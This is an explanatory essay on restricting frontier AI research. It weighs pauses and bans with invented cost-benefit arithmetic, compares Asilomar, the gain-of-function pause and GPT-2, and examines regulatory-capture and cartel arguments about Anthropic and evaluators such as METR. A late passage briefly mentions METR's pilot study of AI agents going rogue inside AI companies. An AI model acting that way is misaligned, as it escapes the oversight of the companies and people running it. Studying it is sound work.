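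The precedents show that governments have restricted research, but not that they were right to. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop a magazine from printing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the nuclear secrecy rule violates free speech. Until 1996, American law treated many encryption methods as military equipment. Encryption now protects ordinary online banking and shopping, so that precedent is better evidence for the critics, because it shows how badly officials can misjudge which knowledge is dangerous.

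Scher and colleagues reply that their restrictions would be narrow and would leave research on particular applications alone. But the boundary would be hard to draw. A better way of training a model to find drugs might also be a better way of training general models, and the scientist who discovered it might not know whether it was until after the experiment. Scher and colleagues accept that the restrictions would have to be "somewhat broad within AI". They also suggest in a footnote that countries might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Faced with penalties like that, many people would abandon harmless research that came near the boundary.

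Governments might be able to avoid most of this by stopping production of new AI chips instead. Peter Barnett and two colleagues, who describe this option, say that rival countries could easily check on each other, for instance with satellite images and measurements of electricity use. They think it might delay dangerous AI by decades without restricting algorithms. This is hard to reconcile with the draft agreement's claim that a research ban is necessary, especially since all three helped write the draft. Stopping chip production would leave scientists freer, but it would deprive everyone else of chips for harmless uses, and it would fail if algorithms improved quickly enough on existing chips.

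### Can safety research wait for better models?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two reasons why slowing AI development might also slow safety research. Researchers learn about dangerous behaviour by studying capable models, and what they find in weak ones may not apply to strong ones. Capable models can also do some of the safety research. If safety work always needed the next model, a pause would stop progress in both AI capabilities and safety, and achieve nothing.

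Scher and colleagues reply that relying on AI to solve the problem is a gamble, because early systems may not be good enough and more capable ones may be too dangerous to trust. This is a good reason not to count on automated safety research, but it doesn't show that people can learn what they need from present models.

The effect of a pause on safety research depends on its length. Researchers still can't explain why today's models behave as they do, so they would have plenty to study during a 90-day wait. Anthropic's trial also exempts safety work. After ten years with the same models, researchers might be learning much less. A government that wanted a long halt could let a few closely supervised laboratories build somewhat larger models for safety research, but it would have to decide who runs them.

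### Counting the lives on both sides

Medical and economic benefits would also arrive later. Scher and colleagues would let existing models and drug-discovery research continue, which reduces the delay but doesn't remove it. A better general model might have found treatments that a specialised one would miss, and some people who would have lived will die before those treatments exist.

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that AI kills everyone, and a restriction reduces that risk by a fifth, to 4 per cent. With 8 billion people in the world, the restriction saves 80 million lives on average. Suppose it also delays the benefits of AI by two years, and each year of delay leads to 5 million deaths that AI would have prevented. The delay then leads to 10 million deaths, so the restriction saves a net 70 million lives on average.

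The restriction might also create new risks. Governments could go to war over a suspected data centre, or a careless developer could be the first to reach a dangerous level of AI capability. If developers kept collecting chips and ideas during a pause, AI development could surge when it ended. Each percentage point of added extinction risk means 80 million more deaths on average, so the net gain of 70 million lives disappears if the restriction adds more than 0.875 points.

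In symbols, with a world population N, an initial risk p, a proportional reduction r, an added risk a, a delay of D years and L lives lost per year of delay, the restriction saves lives if

N × (p × r − a) > D × L.

If the initial risk is only 0.5 per cent, the same restriction saves 8 million lives but loses 10 million, so it is not worthwhile even if it adds no risk. With these assumptions about the reduction and the delay, the restriction is worthwhile only if the initial risk is above 0.625 per cent.

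| Initial risk | Reduction | Delay | Lives lost per year of delay | Lives saved | Lives lost to delay | Added risk that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | A fifth | 2 years | 5 million | 80 million | 10 million | 0.875 points |
| 0.5% | A fifth | 2 years | 5 million | 8 million | 10 million | Fails already |
| 5% | A fifth | 2 years | 30 million | 80 million | 60 million | 0.25 points |
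| 5% | A fifth | 20 years | 5 million | 80 million | 100 million | Fails already |
| 5% | A fiftieth | 3 months | 5 million | 8 million | 1.25 million | About 0.08 points |

In the table, the 20-year halt loses more lives than it saves only because it is given the same reduction in risk as the two-year halt. Its supporters would say it reduces the risk by much more. At an initial risk of 5 per cent, it would have to remove more than a quarter of the risk to save more lives than it lost. The three-month wait would need to reduce the risk only very slightly, but a small added risk would make it harmful.

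Only the population is well known among these inputs. Researchers' estimates of the initial risk range from below 1 per cent to above 25 per cent. The figure of 5 million lives a year assumes that AI would prevent about one in twelve of the roughly 60 million deaths each year. It would be much higher if AI cured most diseases, and lower if AI mainly improved office software. A halt might also delay the benefits by less than its own length, because people would still be learning to use existing models.

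The calculation also counts only people alive today. Someone who cares equally about all the generations who would never be born after an extinction should give the harm from delay very little weight, and judge a restriction almost entirely by whether it removes more risk than it adds.

How much a restriction would reduce the danger and how much risk it would add are the hardest things to estimate, and both depend on what other countries do. If China were six months behind and kept going, a two-year American halt would postpone a dangerous model by about six months. A Chinese company would then build it, and American researchers might not be able to examine it. If both countries stopped and could check on each other, the same halt might give researchers the full two years.

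## What happened when other research was paused on safety grounds?

In 1974, biologists stopped their new experiments although nobody knew how dangerous the experiments were or how much good stopping would do. The US government paused funding for some virus research in 2014, and OpenAI held back a language model in 2019. Both also acted before they knew whether the danger was real.

### Recombinant DNA

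Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that can cause tumours into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught a summer course she attended, feared that the bacteria might spread cancer. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), Berg was indignant when Pollack told him so, but he gave up that part of the work. By 1973 Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco, had simplified the technique enough for many laboratories to use it.

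Scientists in the field asked for the pause themselves. Scientists at a 1973 conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and Berg gathered a few leading researchers to discuss them. He later told Discover that they didn't know whether there was any danger, so the only honest thing was to write to their colleagues. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, July 1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The eleven signatories admitted that they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. One of them, David Baltimore, set aside his own work on polio.

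Every laboratory seems to have complied with the moratorium on recombinant DNA research. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports this. Berg and Singer both helped to organise the conference that followed, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* gives the same account. The full moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to end it. They made little progress until the last evening, when lawyers explained that scientists could be personally liable for an accident.

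The organisers worked through the night on a compromise. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, recommended that most work resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk. The precautions would be strictest at first and change as people learned more. A few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, would stay off limits.

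In mid-1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research, turned the recommendations into guidelines. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers. A separate scale covered the bacteria themselves, and its middle level required a strain so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. NIH could withdraw money from anyone who broke the rules, but companies spending their own money did not have to follow them.

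By early 1978 Berg had drafted a new letter saying that more than 250 studies had given no indication of harm. NIH relaxed the guidelines that December. In January 1980 it lowered the containment requirements for some experiments with the strain used in about 80 per cent of studies, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). By 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and good high schools taught them.

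European governments, unlike the American one, tightened their rules. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how the European Molecular Biology Organization argued in 1988 that the law should regulate products by their properties, not by the technique used to make them. Two European directives of 1990 regulated by technique instead, and Germany passed a strict gene technology law the same year. So the American experience doesn't show that governments reliably loosen precautionary rules once scientists are reassured.

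### Were the scientists keeping outsiders away?

Critics of Asilomar said that scientists had regulated themselves so that nobody else would. A good deal of evidence supports this. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss who should control the research, as well as eugenics, but did not. Baltimore opened the meeting by excluding military uses and the genetic engineering of people from discussion. Berg and Singer say that the agenda was deliberately narrow because time was short and those applications were speculative. But they also count it as a success that the United States avoided restrictive national legislation.

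The strongest version of the charge is hard to maintain, since the 1974 letter called for a government agency, NIH, to supervise the work, and journalists attended the conference. But NIH was hardly an independent regulator, because it also funded the research. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff saw this as an irreconcilable conflict of interest, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. NIH added six non-biologists to its advisory committee only in December 1978.

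When outsiders had a say, they were less hostile than many scientists had feared. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, debated a total ban on recombinant DNA research. It settled on a three-month moratorium and a review board of local residents, including a nun and an engineer. After more than 100 hours of testimony, the board recommended rules very close to NIH's, and the council adopted them. This suggests the Asilomar organisers could have included more laypeople without losing the compromise.

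The New York legislature passed a bill restricting recombinant DNA research, and the governor vetoed it in 1977 only after furious lobbying by biologists, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). Members of Congress had introduced 16 bills by 1978, but none became law. Berg, who had asked for the original pause, spent much of this period fighting legislation. A critic could say that he wanted restraint only while scientists controlled it. Berg could reply that the evidence had changed, which was true by 1978 but less clearly so when the first bills appeared.

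Opponents of the bills questioned the other side's motives. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* accused "political demagogues and professional doomsayers" of exploiting the issue. Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge did enjoy annoying Harvard, and he talked about Frankenstein. But his council adopted moderate rules, so his motives were a poor guide to the policy.

Money was also at stake. Cohen and Boyer signed the 1974 letter, and that November Stanford applied for a patent on their technique. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) quotes a Stanford official who worried about how it would look to seek a patent while advising other scientists to "go slow". Few people at Asilomar knew about the application. When a colleague asked Cohen about it there, he refused to discuss it.

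The patent was probably not the reason for the moratorium, because Berg's committee met in April 1974 and Stanford's licensing manager became interested only after a newspaper article in May. Cohen and Boyer were not part of the original group and added their names later. Cohen told the university's lawyer that he would not profit personally. But he had already filed his invention with Stanford by the time the letter appeared, and colleagues deciding how far to trust him would have wanted to know that.

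James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the letter but soon regretted it. At Asilomar he wanted to lift the moratorium with or without guidelines, arguing that nobody could measure the risks. He later called the pause "a silly emotional response" and the whole affair "hopelessly overblown", and in 1978 he published a piece titled *Democratization of the Asilomar Folly*.

Watson was largely right that there was little danger. Berg and Singer concede that the scientists who saw no risk were correct, since laboratories had carried out millions of experiments without incident. But he couldn't have known this in 1974. Being unable to measure a risk is no reason to assume it is zero, and a seven-month delay to find out more was a fairly small sacrifice. His complaint is stronger against the years of political argument that followed, which took up a great deal of scientists'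 time and could easily have produced much worse laws.

### Gain-of-function research

The gain-of-function research that worries people makes a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Supporters said such work would help health agencies recognise dangerous mutations in wild viruses. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to pause the work for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

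The call for a longer pause came from other scientists. In July 2014 the Cambridge Working Group, whose members included the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, asked for a halt to experiments that might create pandemic pathogens until someone had properly assessed their risks and benefits. That summer, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had possibly exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and forgotten vials of smallpox had turned up in a government storeroom.

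A rival group, Scientists for Science, replied that existing precautions were adequate and the research was essential. Virologists accused the critics of exaggerating the danger, while the critics pointed out that the virologists' grants were at stake. Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory had a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier answered that such an accident should happen less than once in 33 billion years. Even the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is more than three million times higher than his figure, so at least one estimate was badly wrong.

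On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more virulent in mammals, or more transmissible between them through the air. It asked researchers with existing grants to pause voluntarily. The policy did not cover privately funded work. Officials could exempt a project if it was urgently needed for public health or national security. The pause initially affected 21 projects, and NIH later let ten of them continue, five on flu and five on MERS.

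It was hard to define which experiments the pause covered, so its effect could depend on one official's reading of the definition. In 2016 NIH asked EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit, whether the bat coronavirus experiments it was supporting at the Wuhan Institute of Virology fell under the pause. NIH decided that they did not, provided that the researchers stopped work and reported it if any new virus grew more than ten times better than the original. In 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report promptly that an altered virus had made mice sicker, which EcoHealth disputed. The viruses in those experiments were too distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19 to have been its source, and whether that virus came from a laboratory at all is still in dispute.

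The government lifted the pause in December 2017, after a risk assessment of about 1,000 pages and a report from its biosecurity advisers. A panel at the Department of Health and Human Services would review the riskiest proposals before they were funded. Its deliberations were confidential, and it reviewed only a handful of projects. In 2019 *Science* magazine revealed that the panel had approved new work by Fouchier and Kawaoka, the two scientists whose experiments had started the dispute.

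A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order suspending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until officials wrote a replacement policy. The order covers any infectious agent or toxin, not just the three kinds of virus covered by the 2014 pause, and bars funding for such work in China and Iran. Violators can lose federal research money for up to five years. That summer NIH identified dozens of projects for possible suspension, including studies of tuberculosis. Officials missed their 120-day deadline for the new policy. This left researchers with a broad suspension that had no end date, which is close to what opponents of the 2014 pause had feared.

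### GPT-2

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages but did not restrict its research, and it went on building larger models. In February 2019 it announced the language model, which had 1.5 billion parameters and could write fairly convincing paragraphs, but published only a much smaller version. It said people might use the full model to produce fake news, spam or impersonations. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who are now at Anthropic and argue for pacing AI development, worked at OpenAI at the time.

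Other researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. Anima Anandkumar, then at Nvidia and Caltech, said OpenAI was hyping the model, spreading fear and preventing others from reproducing the work. Withholding the model attracted far more attention than an ordinary release would have, but OpenAI also gave up some of the credit that researchers get when others use their work.

OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, by which time it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Readers in a Cornell study rated the credibility of the full model's writing at 6.91 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.72 for the August version, so holding back the full model was achieving little. Two recent graduates of Brown University had also published a copy of the full model in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing, so the restriction had lasted only six months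 in practice.

The fears about GPT-2 look exaggerated now. People do use language models for spam and fraud, but they use much better models than GPT-2. OpenAI's defenders can say that the delay did almost no harm and gave outsiders time to study misuse and detection. The critics were right that the model was not very dangerous, but that doesn't prove OpenAI was only pretending to worry.

### What a missing disaster can prove

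If people restrict research and the disaster they feared never comes, the restriction may have prevented it, or there may never have been any danger. A disaster is about equally unlikely in both cases, so its absence is weak evidence for either explanation.

Suppose, with invented figures, that every thousand recombinant DNA experiments had a 1 per cent chance of starting an outbreak without special containment and a 0.01 per cent chance with it. The chance of no outbreak in 5,000 contained experiments would be 0.9999^5, or 99.95 per cent, compared with 100 per cent if there were no danger at all. Scientists would therefore learn almost nothing about whether the danger was real from 5,000 contained experiments without an outbreak.

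The evidence became much stronger once NIH relaxed its rules. On the same assumptions, a million uncontained experiments would have only about a one in 23,000 chance (0.99^1000) of causing no outbreak. Laboratories did very large numbers of ordinary experiments with few precautions and nothing happened, so Berg and Singer could be confident that such experiments were safe. This doesn't show that the experiments that stayed off limits, such as those with the most dangerous pathogens, would have been safe.

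NIH based its decision to remove the precautions partly on an examination of how a disaster would have to happen, which can reveal more than waiting to see whether one does. By 1978 specialists in infectious disease had concluded that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not live in a healthy human gut, so a disaster probably could not happen in the way Pollack had feared.

The gain-of-function pause provides much weaker evidence. If ten laboratories had continued their work for the three years of the pause, each with a 0.1 per cent chance per year of starting a pandemic (Lipsitch and Inglesby's higher estimate), there would still have been a 97 per cent chance that none of them started one. Three years without a pandemic from this research were therefore likely whether Lipsitch or Fouchier was right, and with or without the pause.

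The same problem will affect any restriction on AI. If governments impose a waiting period and no catastrophe follows, supporters will say that it worked and opponents will say that it was never needed. Lifting the restriction to find out who is right is a reasonable experiment if failures start small and people can recover from them, but a terrible one if the first serious failure could kill everyone.

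### Does the comparison with AI hold?

The 1974 moratorium on some gene-splicing experiments worked partly because eleven respected people could influence almost everyone whose cooperation it needed. That would be harder in AI, where the leading companies employ thousands of technical staff and many more people have the relevant skills. But AI is easier to restrict in one respect, because a frontier model still needs an enormous and expensive cluster of chips, whereas gene splicing soon needed only ordinary laboratory equipment.

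The bigger difference is who funds the research. NIH could enforce its guidelines because most researchers depended on its grants, and the gain-of-function pause also worked through funding. Private investors pay for most frontier AI development, so withdrawing grants would hardly affect it. Restricting AI research would require a law or an agreement among companies, and both are harder to obtain than a grant condition.

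Even in biology, researchers became less disciplined about safety rules once there was money to be made. In 1977, researchers in San Francisco who were racing to clone the insulin gene used DNA that NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that they kept working with the resulting clones after discovering the breach, though they eventually destroyed them. Boyer, who had co-founded Genentech in 1976, found a legal way around the rules. The rules were mainly meant for natural DNA, so Genentech built an artificial insulin gene, and it won the race. AI developers already have much stronger commercial incentives, and they would probably look just as hard for exceptions.

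International competition is also more serious now. Scientists from 16 countries attended Asilomar, but they came as individuals. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect a month later, was an agreement between states. That treaty is a worrying precedent for AI because it had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining. Scientists observed a voluntary moratorium without inspections, but no government then thought its security depended on splicing genes first.

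Asilomar is a better precedent for a short wait than for a long ban. The biologists stopped a few kinds of experiment for seven months, knew from the start that a conference would reconsider the decision, and loosened the rules as evidence came in. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is shorter, although companies would have to repeat it for each model with a large gain in capability. None of these cases shows that a whole field would restrain its research for decades, which the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues might require.

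## Would restrictions benefit the companies that ask for them?

Stanford's patent on gene splicing was worth little compared with the money now at stake in AI. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). A rule that handicapped its competitors even slightly could be worth billions of dollars to its shareholders. Economists have a theory of how companies profit from regulation, and it fits some of the proposed restrictions much better than others.

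### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain the regulation they want and that it mainly serves them. One thing they want is protection from new competitors. If a rule costs 300 million people $1 a year each and brings three companies $100 million each, the companies have a strong reason to lobby for it, while hardly anyone else has a reason to find out that it exists. Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. States where farmers owned many trucks tended to have looser limits, as he had predicted.

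Capture can also make rules weaker. *Regulatory Capture* (2026) describes the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling in the United States until the Deepwater Horizon platform exploded in 2010, killing eleven workers. Its staff had accepted meals, gifts and some illegal payments from the companies they regulated, and had rubber-stamped inspection reports. Those companies wanted less oversight, rather than strict rules that would keep rivals out. Anyone who accuses an AI company of capture should say whether they mean it wants stricter rules or weaker ones, because evidence for one is often evidence against the other.

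Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained in 1983 why rules that profit some businesses often have sincere supporters. Some American states banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported it because it closed their legal competitors for the day. The two groups didn't need to meet. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for a law that also made money for the bootleggers.

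Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI start-ups, applied the idea of "Baptists and bootleggers" to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists are people who sincerely believe AI threatens humanity. His bootleggers are the heads of AI companies, who would earn more if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source developers. Andreessen thought the bootleggers usually win. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists.

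In 2023, the obvious person to suspect of self-interest was Altman, who had just asked the US Senate for an agency to license the development of large models. Econlib's *Beware Calls for AI Regulation* described this as a way for OpenAI to reduce the number of competitors by government order instead of by improving its product. A licence is a stronger barrier than an audit because the agency can refuse a newcomer altogether.

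### What an audit costs a small company

Suppose a law requires every AI developer to pay $20 million for a yearly audit. That would be 0.04 per cent of revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion a year, and 40 per cent for one that brings in $50 million. The smaller company would probably have to close or sell itself to a larger one.

The large company's profits could even rise. If a fifth of its revenue is profit, it needs another $100 million in sales, an increase of only 0.2 per cent, to cover the cost of the audit. It might easily gain that much from the customers of rivals that had closed.

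Most of this effect disappears if small companies are exempt. Illinois became the first US state to require yearly independent audits of AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits apply only to large frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines these as developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The table shows the cost of the imaginary $20 million audit as a share of revenue.

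| Yearly revenue | Everyone pays | Only companies above $500 million pay |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 40% | 0 |
| $499 million | 4% | 0 |
| $501 million | 4% | 4% |
| $5 billion | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $50 billion | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The exemption protects the start-up but not the mid-sized company, which still pays a hundred times the share of its revenue that the giant pays. It also discourages companies just below the threshold from growing. A company that grew from $499 million to $501 million in revenue would take in $2 million more but face a $20 million bill. If a fifth of its revenue is profit before that bill, it would have to reach about $599 million in revenue to earn as much as it did at $499 million.

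Counting affiliates stops a large company from hiding its research in a small subsidiary. But a start-up controlled by a large company could then owe the full cost of an audit before it had sold anything.

Revenue is also a poor guide to danger when a developer gives its models away. An open-weight developer with rich backers could train a very capable model, earn almost nothing, avoid the audit and publish weights that nobody can take back. Anthropic's June framework would cover some of these developers because it also applies to companies that spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

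Exempting small companies doesn't help open-weight developers that grow large. If a rule requires a developer to withdraw a dangerous model or monitor how customers use it, a company that has published the model's weights can't comply.

The Illinois law may also cause trouble for small companies that adapt other people's models. It counts the computing operations used in the original training run as well as in later modifications. Depending on how officials read this, a company that made cheap changes to a very large open-weight model might itself become a frontier developer. It would not need the yearly audit, but it would have to report critical safety incidents, a duty that LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists for all frontier developers.

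### What Sacks said, and when

Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, made the best-known accusation of capture on X on 14 October 2025, in reply to a post by Jack Clark. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy", which he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, Bloomberg). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

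Sacks's complaint about state laws is sound in principle. If many states each require a different report, a company with a large legal department can cope much better than one with a single lawyer. But this argument works only if the laws apply to small companies. In a post on X in August 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones, and that California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, completely exempts companies below $500 million in revenue. That slightly overstates the exemption, since SB 53 does put some reporting duties on smaller frontier developers. Still, those duties apply only to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, which few start-ups can afford.

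Sacks used the phrase "a DMV for AI" at least a month before the August argument to which Kahn dates it. (The DMV, or Department of Motor Vehicles, is the American licensing office famous for its queues.) He used it in All-In's *Can the AI Industry Regulate Itself?* (2026), the 18 July episode of the podcast he co-hosts. The hosts were discussing Demis Hassabis's proposal for a standards body that the industry would pay for and the federal government would oversee. Companies would submit frontier models 30 days before release. The proposed body was modelled on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves.

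In July, Sacks thought Hassabis's plan would be "infinitely better" than a government agency, which he said would turn into a DMV. By August, he was comparing the plan itself to a DMV and calling its self-regulation a "total fig leaf", in remarks that Freedom Bunker quotes. He may have decided that the proposed body would be less independent of the government than he had first understood. The DMV comparison is mainly an objection to delay. Sacks said that US regulators take five to nine years to certify a new aircraft design, while AI companies release new models every couple of months.

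A mandatory waiting period would also help some companies at the expense of others, depending on which models it covers. If every model must wait 90 days, a start-up with enough money for a year uses up a quarter of it, while a very large company is barely affected. Making only models that advance the frontier wait would instead delay the leading companies and let their competitors catch up. Sacks told Hassabis that the body should review only models that advance the frontier. Amodei roughly agrees with Sacks on this point, saying he wants tougher tests for frontier models than for those behind them.

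Kahn answers Sacks by pointing out that San Francisco regulates restaurants closely and still has more than 3,000. He admits that big chains can probably comply more cheaply, but says the public is better off with food safety rules than without them. The comparison somewhat understates the risk to competition in AI, because so few companies can build a frontier model that losing even one would matter. But audits would be a small part of those companies' costs. If a model costs $1 billion to train, a $20 million audit adds only 2 per cent.

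Sacks has an interest in the outcome too. Gizmodo notes that he made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies, some of which might do better without regulation.

### Is pacing a cartel?

The strongest version of the charge is about agreements among large companies, which exemptions for small ones don't address. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* grants that Amodei may have some benevolent intentions, but argues that pacing would let the leading companies stop competing so hard. They spend heavily on training because each fears being overtaken. Suppose two companies each spend $30 billion a year on new models just to keep up with each other. If both cut this to $20 billion, each saves $10 billion and neither loses customers to the other, but everyone else gets better models later. Companies that agreed to this on their own would risk breaking antitrust law,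 and Amodei has asked for a narrow waiver so that they can discuss safety.

The American Conservative gives two precedents. During the Great Depression, Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed that trade associations keep prices up with the government's help. His plan covered only companies with at least 50 employees, so exempting small companies does not prove that a scheme is innocent. American railways also lobbied for a rule that everyone must publish their prices, which made it hard for any railway to undercut the others with secret discounts. The magazine suggests that embedded evaluators could similarly make sure that no AI company breaks ranks.

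This is a serious objection, and Amodei's reply only partly answers it. He wrote in August that pacing should slow the very best models without constraining companies that are catching up. Under that rule, a company six months behind would catch up after a six-month slowdown. That is evidence against a cartel, since established companies don't usually form cartels that give away their lead. But once the challenger caught up, the limits would apply to it too, and all the leading companies could then save money by moving slowly together.

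The railway comparison is weaker. An evaluator can check whether a company tests its models properly and still keep the company's prices and plans from its rivals. But the magazine would have a point if the companies used the waiver to share training schedules or agree on release dates.

It also says that the companies want a cartel because they are losing money. That fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, which had made a profit for two quarters in a row by September, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

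The magazine suspects that open-weight models are the real target, and it has a good example of how useful they can be. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack, Claude's safeguards stopped it from using Anthropic's models, so it used GLM, a Chinese open-weight model. A rule that drove such models off the market would let a few companies decide what defenders may ask a model. But Amodei wrote in his August post that the rules should leave room for open-weight models, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to eliminate them.

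### Who pays the evaluators?

Dave Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, thinks Amodei believes what he says but doesn't want his company, Anthropic, to shape the rules. He argues that Anthropic's concern for safety gives way to its commercial ambitions, citing its plans to sell shares to the public, and that it can revise its proposals whenever they become inconvenient. A law would still bind Anthropic if the company changed its position or replaced its chief executive.

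Karpf is unfair in one respect. He writes that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself, but in the September essay Karpf was criticising, Amodei called regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method of pacing. In the November essay, which Zvi quotes, Amodei says nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

Karpf's objection to embedded evaluators is much stronger. He says supervisors inside banks are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators at Anthropic, which advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator with the same skills who earned a fifth of that, $80,000, would sooner or later apply for a job at the company they were checking. If the company's own funders paid evaluators as much as its employees earn, the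 evaluators would have a different reason to go easy on it. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

Amodei named METR as an example of a suitable evaluator. The American Conservative says that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. The magazine adds that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela.

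METR's funding statement neither confirms nor rules out the claim about Open Philanthropy. METR says it is funded by donations, plus a small income from a contract, and names supporters including the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the AI Security Institute, a British government body. Open Philanthropy isn't among them, but the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds, which pass on money from other donors. Some groups publish more, such as Epoch AI, a research group whose *Support us* page lists every donation of at least $70,000, including $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

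METR's list of supporters includes Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both have links to Anthropic that the American Conservative doesn't mention. Eric Schmidt, who funds Schmidt Sciences, and Jaan Tallinn, the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both invested in Anthropic in 2021. This doesn't show that either man has influenced METR's findings, and METR has many other donors, but a government choosing an evaluator for Anthropic should want to know about these links.

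METR has become stricter about donations from employees of AI companies. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to such donations as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. METR now says that it cannot accept any donations from employees of frontier companies.

Barnes also acknowledged that the companies give METR free access to their models, and METR probably depends on that more than on any donor. METR's *Why donate?* describes a pilot report on the risk of AI agents going rogue inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and METR could not have done the same work if they had refused. Karpf quotes another writer, SE Gyges, who says that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. This is a better criticism than the one about Karnofsky's marriage, and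 replacing METR's donors wouldn't fix the problem. Voluntary access is worth something, since METR did publish embarrassing findings about OpenAI's agents in August, but OpenAI could have kept METR out.

The American Conservative also reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting firm, $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If that is right, it is a far more direct conflict of interest than anything in METR's funding statement, because Accenture would have a strong financial reason not to displease Anthropic.

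### What the companies would give up

Pacing would cost frontier companies much more than audits would. If a 60-day wait cost a company with $50 billion in revenue just 1 per cent of a year's sales, it would lose $500 million, or 25 times the price of the hypothetical $20 million audit. Whether it still gained overall would depend on how much it saved on training and how many customers it lost to challengers.

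Anthropic has already made some sacrifices that its rivals have not. Besides delaying its next model, it moved dozens of technical staff from teams such as pretraining and reinforcement learning to safety and related work, and it was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News. If Anthropic only wanted to burden its competitors, it could have waited for a law that covered everyone. But it can reverse these decisions at any time, and a reputation for caution may help it recruit staff and win customers. Amodei says that Anthropic's good practices attract job candidates and that this pushes other companies to copy them.

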